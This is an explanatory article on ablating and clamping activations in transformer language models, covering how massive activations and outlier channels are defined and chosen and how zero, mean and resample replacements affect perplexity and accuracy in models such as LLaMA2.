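# Clamping Activations in a Language Model: Disabling Large and Small Channels and Reading the Results

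## What is switched off: channels, activations and ablation

A large language model computes millions of numbers between reading a prompt and producing the next word. Ablation is a way to find which of those numbers the model depends on. A researcher overwrites some of them while the model runs and measures what the model can no longer do. Holding the overwritten numbers at a fixed value, such as zero or an average, is called clamping. Ablation is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Engineers who compress models are also interested in it, because a few very large numbers make compression harder.

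### One token's path through the model

The models are decoder-only transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Llama family, a series of open models from Meta that many later models resemble. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector then goes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately.

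Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update from it and adds the update on:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, so a number an early block adds stays until a later block cancels it.

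The RMSNorm in the formula is a rescaling step that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for an older method, LayerNorm. It divides each entry of the vector by the vector's root-mean-square size:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\text{RMS}(h)}\, g_i, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the vector and $g_i$ is a gain, a scale factor that the model learns for each entry. Doubling the whole vector also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same. Doubling a single entry makes the others come out smaller, because all the entries share one divisor. This effect is too small to notice if the doubled entry was tiny, but large if it supplied most of the sum of squares. The division applies only to the copy that the block works on. The residual stream keeps its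 raw size, so very large numbers can survive there through many layers.

An attention block runs several heads in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

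$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

with $d$ the width of the head. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights, and a further matrix brings the outputs of all heads back to full width before the block adds them to the residual stream. Two features of the softmax matter for ablation. It is exponential, so raising one score by 3 multiplies that token's weight relative to any other by about 20. And the weights always sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing; in practice much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that draws attention whatever its meaning.

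Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, adds information about the tokens' positions to the dot product, which otherwise has none. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that the method splits each query and key into pairs of channels and rotates each pair, as an arrow in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair number $k$ turns by $\theta^{-2(k-1)/d}$ radians per token, where $\theta$ is 10,000 by default, so the fastest pair turns one radian per token and the slowest about a ten-thousandth of one. The dot product then depends on the two tokens' positions only through the distance between them. Over a distance of 100 tokens, the fastest pair makes about sixteen full turns, while the slowest turns by about a hundredth of a radian. Inserting one extra word between them therefore changes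 the fast pairs' contributions a lot and the slow pairs' very little, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning for this reason. The attention score is a sum with one term per pair, so overwriting a single query channel changes exactly one term.

The feed-forward block takes one token's normalised vector, widens it (typically by a factor of three or four) and narrows it again:

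$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The formula therefore multiplies two projections of the same vector, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the largest numbers in the residual stream mainly to this multiplication. After the last layer, another RMSNorm and matrix produce a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

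This description fits Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which all use RMSNorm, RoPE and a gated feed-forward block, according to Sebastian Raschka, who documents the designs of open models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead used LayerNorm and learned a vector for each position. Some newer models differ more. The autumn 2026 entries in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* include models with four parallel residual streams, models with layers that have no position encoding, and hybrids that replace most attention layers with a more efficient mechanism. However, a plain Llama-style model with 33 billion parameters also came out in October.

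### Activations, channels and tokens

At any one layer, the residual stream is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. Four tokens and four columns are enough to show what a researcher might switch off. The numbers here are illustrative, but their sizes are realistic for LLaMA2-7B, based on measurements in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

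| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2,600 | 7.1 |
| is | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| warm | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 7.4 |
| . | 0.2 | 0.3 | 800 | 6.9 |

Each cell is one activation, each column is a channel (the same coordinate across all tokens), and each row is one token's complete vector. Channel 3 is enormous at two tokens and ordinary at the other two. Channel 4 never comes near 2,600, but it is well above channels 1 and 2 at every token. So "disabling a large channel" could mean overwriting two cells of channel 3, all of channel 3, or all of channel 4, either at one layer or at every layer. These are different experiments, and a report needs to state which one it describes.

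In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence yields about 40,000 activations per layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that at most four of these are massive, with the largest about 10,000 times the median size, and that the massive activations always occur in channels 1415 and 2533. Each head's queries and keys form similar grids with narrower rows, in which a channel is one coordinate of that head's query or key vector.

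A column may not be a sensible thing to study, because the residual stream has no "privileged basis", as Elhage and colleagues point out. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different columns. (With RMSNorm, this works once the gains have moved into the next matrix.) Nothing in the architecture makes coordinate 1415 special, though training evidently does, since the same two columns stand out in text after text. The argument is still a reason to doubt that one column holds one concept. It applies only partly to queries and keys, because RoPE assigns each pair of channels its own rotation speed, and a rotation that mixed fast pairs with slow ones would change what the head computes.

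### Overwriting a number in a running model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version of clamping, called a hard intervention, in which a constant replaces the rule that would have computed a variable and every other rule stays the same. In a transformer, the model runs normally up to the chosen layer, where a few lines of code write the chosen value into the chosen cells. Every later step then runs on the altered grid with the model's weights unchanged. Running the same prompt without the extra code gives the ordinary output, so any difference between the two sets of probabilities comes from the overwriting. Geiger and colleagues note that people who study brains, economies or the weather have no comparable control over their subject.

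Ablation is a broader term than clamping. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists zero ablation, mean ablation and random-noise ablation, and mentions "knockout" as another name for ablation. Zero and mean ablation are forms of clamping when the replacement is a fixed number. Adding random noise degrades the information in the activation but lets its value keep varying, so it is ablation but not clamping.

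Merely observing that a channel is large gives much weaker evidence. A researcher can plot the grid, see channel 3 tower over its neighbours and still not know whether any later layer makes use of it, since the next matrix might multiply it by weights close to zero. The study of RoPE by Barbero and colleagues shows the gap well. In Gemma 7B, a Google model whose heads have 128 pairs of channels each, they measured the average length of the query and key arrows in every pair and found the greatest lengths among the slow pairs. Length sets a ceiling on a pair's contribution to the attention score, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

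$$|q^{(k)} \cdot k^{(k)}| \le \|q^{(k)}\| \, \|k^{(k)}\|$$

Two long vectors contribute nothing if they are at right angles, because their dot product is zero. Measuring their lengths shows where large effects are possible, but we need an intervention to find out whether those effects occur.

### Prompt, answer and score

An ablation is also applied at a particular stage of processing. A model handles a request in two stages, which Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores each token's keys and values in a cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. It computes a query, key and value for each new token, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache.

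A researcher can ablate during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, during generation, or during both, and the choice changes what the experiment tests. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) removes whole layers in two ways. Removing a layer throughout generation measures how much later layers depend on it overall. Removing it only during prefill tests whether the information it normally writes at that stage still influences the answer. Jin and colleagues overwrite query and key channels only during prefill because they reason that disrupting both stages would damage the model's basic language ability.

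Activations are overwritten only while the model processes the prompt, but the damage continues into decoding. Altered attention during prefill changes the vectors of the prompt's tokens. Later layers compute their keys and values from those vectors, and the cache keeps these keys and values while the model generates the answer. During decoding, all the channels work normally, but the model still attends to the altered keys and values.

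For the size of the damage, many experiments use accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. The other common measure is perplexity, which needs only a stretch of real text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

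The researcher computes perplexity by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token, then flipping the sign and exponentiating. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one fifth would have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity becomes infinite if even one correct token gets a probability of zero. Because the text already exists, the model can process it in a single pass without generating anything.

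### Four numbers out of 40,000

On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the intact LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set its massive activations at one layer (at most four numbers) to zero, the perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not reduce performance.

The result shows that the rest of the model, as trained, cannot run properly with zeros in place of the four large numbers. It does not show that the four small numbers are unimportant, or whether the large ones held information about the text. The large numbers might instead have kept other quantities, such as the divisor in RMSNorm, within the range that later layers need, and perplexity would be infinite in either case. Geiger and colleagues remark that, in one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network,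 since they can account for all its behaviour in terms of weights and vectors; the difficulty is getting from such facts to an explanation that a person can understand. A clamping experiment adds another causal fact, but that fact alone does not explain what the disabled channels do.

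## Choosing which channels to disable

A researcher who wants to disable the large channels must decide where in the model to look, whether to overwrite single activations or whole channels, how to rank them, and how many to overwrite. Published experiments differ on all four points, so two experiments that both remove large values may overwrite entirely different activations.

### The site and the unit

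Researchers usually search for large values in the residual stream, in the queries and keys, or inside the feed-forward block. A channel number applies only within its own site, so channel 12 of a query vector does not correspond to channel 12 of the residual stream.

Even a small change in where activations are zeroed can alter the result completely. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) zeroed massive activations either just before or just after the last matrix in the feed-forward block. Zeroing before the matrix raised the WikiText perplexity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 6.52 to 6.64, while zeroing after it raised perplexity to about 72,000. GPT-2's perplexity hardly changed in either case.

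A search by size can also miss a channel that controls the large ones. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six models and found that a single channel at the input to one feed-forward block determines whether massive activations appear. For them to appear, the channel's value must be high enough in some models and low enough in others. This channel may not be among the largest at its own site.

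Whether to overwrite single values or whole channels matters as much as where in the model to overwrite them. A massive activation is one value at one token, whereas an outlier feature is a whole channel. In LLaMA2-7B, channel 1415 has massive activations at no more than two tokens, so overwriting the whole channel in a 4,096-token text would also replace at least 4,094 ordinary values. Outlier counts also depend on whether values or channels are counted. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token sequence in a model with 6.7 billion parameters, all in six channels.

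### Three definitions of "large"

Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation by two conditions. For token $t$ and channel $c$ of the residual stream at one layer,

$$|h_{t,c}| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |h_{t,c}| \gtrsim 1000 \times \text{median}\,|h|$$

where the median covers every token and channel at that layer. They call the definition loose, and the second condition is "at least or around" 1,000 times. In their LLaMA2-7B example the fifth-largest activation is 156.9 and the median is 0.2, a ratio of nearly 800, but they count only the top four as massive.

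Dettmers and colleagues define an outlier feature as a channel that reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They chose 6.0 because compressing models to 8-bit numbers stopped hurting perplexity once they used higher precision for every channel that reached that magnitude. They set the layer and token percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier feature. They looked for outliers in the inputs to the attention block's matrices and the first feed-forward matrix. In a Llama-style model, most of those inputs are normalised copies of the residual stream, so a value of 6.0 there is not equivalent to 6.0 in the raw stream.

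Jin and colleagues work with queries and keys. For each channel $c$ of head $h$ they compute a norm over the whole sequence, and they call the channel's value massive if the norm is more than five times the average for that head:

$$M_{h,c} = \sqrt{\sum_{t} q_{t,h,c}^2}\,, \qquad M_{h,c} > 5 \times \frac{1}{d}\sum_{c'=1}^{d} M_{h,c'}$$

The same test applies to keys. Because each channel is compared with its head's average, fewer than a fifth of the channels in a head can pass, or at most 25 in a head of 128.

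The three definitions apply to different sites, so all three would never apply to one real grid, but an invented grid shows how much they differ. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, the grid has 16 channels, and every layer looks the same.

| Channel | Magnitudes | Tokens at 6.0 or above | Norm over the sequence | Which definition it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 at one token, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.01% | 300 | Massive activation (one cell only) |
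| B | 7 at 1,000 tokens, 0.1 elsewhere | 10% | 222 | Outlier feature |
| C | 5 at every token | 0% | 500 | Massive value |
| D to P | 0.1 at every token | 0% | 10 each | None |

The three definitions select three different channels. The median is 0.1, so the 300 in channel A is 3,000 times the median and also above 100. No other value in the grid exceeds 100. Channel B is the only one that reaches 6.0 often enough to be an outlier feature. The average norm is 72, so the cut-off for a massive value is 360, and only channel C is above it.

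The norm also makes the selection depend on the length of the text, because a channel with steady, moderate values gains norm as tokens accumulate, while a channel with a single spike does not. If the text had 1,000 tokens, with channel B at 7 for 100 of them, the cut-off would fall to about 178 and channel C's norm to 158. Channel A's norm would still be 300, so it would now count as the massive value instead of C.

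Real models show a similar separation between massive activations and outlier features. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the Dettmers thresholds to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and also required a channel to meet them on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none of these had massive activations. A channel that is enormous at one or two tokens in 4,096 and small at the rest cannot meet the thresholds, because they require large values in at least 6% of positions.

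### Cut-offs that do not transfer

The fixed thresholds come from older models, and activation scale varies much more among newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 open checkpoints on the same 5,000 text samples and recorded each model's largest activation. The peaks ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Parameter count does not explain the differences. Qwen3-32B peaks at 35,328, whereas the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, peaks at 1,512.

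A threshold of 100 is therefore much more selective in some models than in others. In the Gemma3-27B-it layer that Chen and colleagues tabulate, a tenth of all activations are above about 317, so "greater than 100" excludes little and "at least 6.0" probably excludes less. They report massive activations in 20 of the 24 checkpoints in their main analysis. Three of the other four are Qwen3.5 models with small activations overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a peak of 7,968 but a ratio of only about 570.

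However, that ratio doesn't use the original denominator, which is the median over all tokens. Chen and colleagues divide by the median of the one token that carries the peak, which is 13.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their table puts the top 10% of this model's activations at 1.37 and above, so the median over all tokens must be below 1.37. Dividing by that median would give a ratio over 5,800, and the model would pass easily. The table also counts two models as passing although their listed ratios are about 59 and 742, so I would treat the figure of 20 as approximate.

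One alternative is to drop the cut-offs and report how far the largest activation stands above the typical one:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\max |h_\ell|}{\text{median}\, |h_\ell|}$$

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio for Pythia, a family of nine models with publicly available training checkpoints. At the end of training, the ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. The smallest model fails both of Sun's conditions, but a few activations in fixed channels are still far larger than the rest, as in the large models. The ratio is better suited to comparing models because multiplying every activation by ten would leave it unchanged.

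The ratio describes only the tallest spike, so it doesn't show how many channels to disable. In the invented table, it would still be 3,000 without channels B and C, because channel A alone determines it. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026), a study of models that generate video, records each channel's peak over all tokens, keeps channels whose peak is more than three standard deviations above the average peak, and labels them massive if the peak-to-mean ratio exceeds 50. One channel that qualifies peaks at only 45, well below Sun's 100.

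### Signs and averages

Large activations are often negative. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B average about −1,278 and −788. Code that sorts raw values from highest to lowest would put both at the bottom, so a researcher could leave them out of the large set and then disable them with the "small" one.

The ablation formulas in Jin and colleagues' paper have no absolute-value signs, so they could select the wrong channels. For each token and head, one formula replaces the channel with the highest value, and the other, used for comparison, replaces the *n* "smallest" values. In a query with the values −40, 0.2, 3 and 50, the smallest signed value is −40, but the value with the smallest magnitude is 0.2. If the code follows the formulas literally, the comparison could include some of the largest-magnitude values in the head.

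Taking absolute values removes the sign problem, but a channel that stays near 7 at every token still has a similar magnitude to one that swings between −7 and 7. The steady channel is far from zero but close to its own mean, so it barely distinguishes one token from another. A researcher should measure distance from the channel mean to find unusual values and distance from zero to find large ones.

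Mihovch's *Outliers by Design* gives some evidence that the rule for choosing what to disable matters, from a student project on an image classifier with 84.8% accuracy. The experiment zeroed feed-forward values more than three standard deviations from a mean. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when the rule used each channel's own mean and a single standard deviation shared by all channels, and to 6.6% when it used a global mean and each channel's own standard deviation. A likely reason is that channel means within one block differed by as much as 97 units, while the steadiest channels had standard deviations of about 2. A steady channel whose mean was 50 units from the global mean would lose nearly all its values, even if none was unusual for that channel. The evidence is minor, though, because the two rules also use different standard deviations and probably zero different numbers of values, and the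 model processes images rather than text.

### Pairs of channels and shared keys

Queries and keys need extra care because RoPE rotates their channels in pairs. A pair with the values (10, 0) becomes (0, 10) after a quarter turn. Ranking single channels after the rotation would therefore favour one member of the pair at some positions and the other elsewhere, although the pair's length is always 10. Barbero and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the length of each pair instead of the size of each channel. Measuring before the rotation also helps, as *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) does. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, the largest query and key values lie in two bands, which are the two members of the same slowly rotating pair. Jin and colleagues also find matching clusters in the two halves of each head. Disabling a whole frequency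 requires overwriting both members of the pair, because overwriting only one leaves the other contributing to the attention score.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, points out that a common layout pairs channel $j$ with channel $j + d/2$. Counting from zero in a head of 128 channels, channel 0 goes with 64 and channel 1 with 65. The rotation speeds run from fast to slow over the first 64 channels and again over the second 64, so the 32 slowest channels are 48 to 63 and 112 to 127. Disabling the last 32 channels in storage order, 96 to 127, would instead hit one member of each of 32 pairs. Other models store the members of a pair side by side, as Jonasson notes of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and Phi-1 rotates only 32 of its 64 channels.

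Frequencies are therefore easy to mislabel. Jin and colleagues place the massive values in the low-frequency region in their main text, but in their appendix they describe bright lines in the "high-frequency regions" for several of the same models. Computing each channel's frequency from the model's actual layout shows which label is correct.

Researchers can also rank channels by frequency instead of size. Bayram tested heads that copy information from earlier in a text by hiding a random code in a long passage and asking the model for it. Zeroing the 32 lowest-frequency channels in these heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random channels left it at 0.98. Bayram also ranked channels by the size of the weights that produce them, and concluded that frequency identified the channels recall depended on, while this measure of size did not.

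Many models also share keys between heads. In grouped-query attention, which LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B use, several query heads share the same key vector, so overwriting one key channel affects the whole group, while overwriting one query channel affects a single head. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, all the query heads share one rotary key. A report of an experiment that disables "five channels in queries and keys" should therefore give the query and key counts separately.

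### Fixed or chosen afresh, and how many

A researcher can choose channels once, from a sample of texts, and disable the same ones on every prompt, or find the largest values anew for each prompt or even each token. Jin and colleagues select channels over a whole sequence when they define massive values, but their ablation formula selects the highest value separately at each token, which could be in a different channel each time. Disabling fixed channels suits a claim about what those particular channels do, while selecting anew tests what happens when the model loses its largest values, wherever they are.

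In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in the same two channels for every text. They appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so the code has to find those tokens in each prompt. A text with no full stop or line break has only two massive activations instead of four.

A list of channel numbers applies only to the trained model it came from. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) compares three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The top three channels associated with attention sinks were 357, 130 and 966 in the default version and 110, 345 and 27 in another. No two versions had any of their top three channels in common.

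The number of channels to disable depends partly on the ranking results. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrite at most four activations at one layer. Dettmers and colleagues remove at most seven channels, about 0.1% of the input features. Jin and colleagues vary the number of small values from 1 to 20 per token and head, which can mean many replacements in total. For example, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 query vectors per token, so overwriting one channel in each over a 1,000-token prompt replaces about a million numbers. Testing several set sizes shows whether the damage grows gradually or appears suddenly.

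The pseudocode below selects two fixed, equal-sized sets of channels at one site, one with high magnitudes and one with low magnitudes. It keeps rotary pairs together and measures magnitude on texts that are not in the test.

```
# X: activations from sample texts, shape [tokens, channels]
# groups: [0], [1], [2], ...         for the residual stream
#         [0, 64], [1, 65], ...      for a 128-channel rotary head
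#                                    that pairs j with j + 64
# k: number of groups in each set; 2k must not exceed the total

for each group g:
    score[g] = sqrt(average over tokens t of
                    (sum over channels c in g of X[t, c]^2))

ranked = groups sorted by score, lowest first
low    = first k groups in ranked
high   = last k groups in ranked

save low, high, k, the layer, the site and the sample texts
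```

Subtracting each channel's mean from X first would rank the channels by how much they vary instead of by their size. To find massive activations, the code should take the maximum over tokens instead of the average, and also save the token positions. The low set is only one possible comparison, and a weak one if its channels were already close to zero.

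## Choosing the value to put in their place

After choosing the channels, a researcher has to decide what to write into them. The choice matters because most activations have two parts, a level that stays the same from text to text and variation around that level. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output in this way. For a single activation $x$ the split is

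$$x = \mu + \delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average over many prompts and $\delta$ is the current prompt's departure from it. Only $\delta$ can carry information about the current prompt. Writing 0 removes both parts, while writing $\mu$ removes only $\delta$. If the model fails with 0 but works with $\mu$, it needed the level and not the variation.

### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation needs no data, and it tests whether the model can do without the activation. However, 0 is a natural "off" value only for a channel that is normally close to 0. If a channel is usually near 7, setting it to 0 may give later layers an input they never received in training.

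Mean ablation sets a channel to an average, and its effect depends on which average is used. Peak ablation sets the channel to its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed this method in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a channel's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. They suspect that each channel has a default value for inputs that contain nothing relevant to it, and that moving the channel away from this default adds noise to the residual stream. The most common value can be far from the mean. For example, a channel whose values cluster near −3 and 3 may have a mean of about 0, a value it almost never takes.

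These methods all write a fixed value, whereas other ablations write one that changes from text to text. Resample ablation runs the model on a second, randomly chosen text and copies the activation from the same channel and token position. The copied value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of the original information. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component's value is replaced with its value on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

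Counterfactual ablation reduces this problem by copying activations from a matched prompt instead of a random one. A common test, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Copying activations from the same sentence with different names removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Researchers have to design matched prompts for each task, and some tasks may have no good match.

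Adding noise deletes the least, because the original value is still part of the sum. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would obscure an activation of 0.2 but barely change one of 2,600, so comparing large and small channels requires scaling the noise to each channel.

### Several operations called "mean ablation"

"Mean ablation" can refer to at least three calculations on the same saved activations:

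```
# X: saved activations, shape [texts, tokens, channels]

global_mean   = average of X over texts, tokens and channels
                # one number in total
channel_mean  = average of X over texts and tokens
                # one number for each channel
position_mean = average of X over texts
                # one number for each channel at each token position
```

The invented grid from the previous section, with 10,000 tokens and 16 channels, shows how much the replacement values can differ. If all the grid's entries are positive, the replacements for its three large channels are as follows.

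| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 300 at one token, 0.1 elsewhere | 7 at 1,000 tokens, 0.1 elsewhere | 5 at every token |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Global mean | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Channel mean | 0.13 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Most common value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

Setting channel C to its own mean changes nothing, while setting it to the global mean removes about nine tenths of its value. If researchers report only that "mean ablation had no effect", they may have used the channel mean and left the model unchanged.

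Clamping a large channel to the global mean is almost the same as zeroing it, because the global mean in a real model is usually close to zero. Positive and negative activations cancel, and a few large values hardly affect an average over so many entries. For example, a 4,096-token text in LLaMA2-7B has about 16.8 million activations at each layer, so an activation of 2,600 adds less than 0.0002 to the global mean.

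In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) disabled the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most to a grammatical contrast, first by setting them to zero and then by setting them to a single mean taken over all units and layers. In five of seven models, whose means were close to zero, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was only 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, so researchers should compute and report the global mean before treating it as zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for weights instead of activations. In Gemma-3-1B-IT, replacing weights with their global mean had nearly the same effect as zeroing them, while replacing them with row or column means changed the generated text in more variable ways.

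The channel mean can also be a poor replacement, because it may be close to zero. Channel A averages 0.13 over all tokens, so replacing its value of 300 with the mean is nearly the same as zeroing it. The same happens in real models, where an activation of 2,600 at one token in 4,096 adds only about 0.6 to its channel's average. Peak ablation would have this problem too if the bins included every token, since nearly all of the channel's values are ordinary. To keep the constant part of a massive activation, the average has to cover only the tokens where massive activations occur.

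Taking a separate mean for each token position keeps massive values apart from ordinary ones if the massive activation is always at the first token. This does not work for a massive activation at the first full stop, because the full stop comes at a different position in each text, and the mean for a position would mix a few massive values with many ordinary ones.

Computing a separate mean for each position also requires enough texts that reach that position. Li and Janson use 20,000 samples. They point out that if only one prompt is long enough to reach the final position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. They therefore compute one mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

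### How much of a large activation is constant

The average squared change that a clamp makes to an activation has a simple form. Let $x$ be an activation with mean $\mu$, and let $v$ be the fixed value that replaces it. Adding and subtracting $\mu$ gives

$$x - v = (x - \mu) + (\mu - v)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over texts gives

$$E[(x-v)^2] = E[(x-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu - v)\,E[x-\mu] + (\mu - v)^2$$

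The middle term is zero because $x$ is on average equal to $\mu$. The first term is the variance of $x$, so

$$E[(x-v)^2] = \text{Var}(x) + (\mu - v)^2$$

Clamping a channel $x$ to a constant $v$ produces a mean squared change of $\text{Var}(x) + (\mu - v)^2$, where $\mu$ is the channel's mean. The first term comes from removing the channel's variation and is the same for every $v$. The second comes from shifting the channel's average level and is zero only when $v = \mu$, so clamping to the mean gives the smallest mean squared change.

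Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded the mean and standard deviation of individual activations over 100 texts. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. When it is zero that replaces this activation, the average squared change is

$$141.0^2 + 2556.8^2 \approx 19{,}900 + 6{,}537{,}200 \approx 6{,}557{,}100$$

About 99.7% of the change comes from removing the constant and 0.3% from removing the variation. These shares are very different for ordinary activations.

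| Activation | Mean ± standard deviation | Share from the constant | Share from the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B, largest | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| LLaMA2-7B, at the top 1% by size | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 5% | 95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, median size | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 31% | 69% |

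The last two rows are approximate because the published values have only one or two significant digits, but the difference is still clear. Zeroing a massive activation mostly removes a constant, while zeroing an ordinary one mostly removes variation. If zeroing massive activations does more damage than zeroing the same number of ordinary ones, the cause could be the size of the activations, the kind of content removed, or both.

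The formula also covers resampling. If the replacement is a random value $V$ that is independent of $x$, its own variance is added to the total:

$$E[(x-V)^2] = \text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(V) + (\mu - E[V])^2$$

Resampling replaces $x$ with a value copied from another text. That value has the same mean and variance as $x$, so the expected squared change is $2\,\text{Var}(x)$, twice as much as when the mean replaces $x$. For the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, the typical (root-mean-square) change would be about 199 with resampling, 141 with the mean and 2,561 with zero.

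Replacing an activation with its mean gives the smallest squared change of any constant, but it can still do a lot of damage. Li and Janson show that the mean is also the best constant for the model's output if the output depends linearly on the activation. Transformers are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be a poor replacement.

### Zero and mean in LLaMA2

Sun, Chen and colleagues used both replacements on the same massive activations. They overwrote the activations once, in the output of the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B this is layer 2, where a text normally has four massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B it is layer 4, where there are two, both at the first token, in channels 2100 and 4743. They computed the means from 100 sequences of RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

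They then measured perplexity on text from WikiText, C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (books). They also averaged the models' accuracy without worked examples on five sets of questions about reading, physical common sense, pronouns and school science.

| Model and replacement | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
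| LLaMA2-7B, mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

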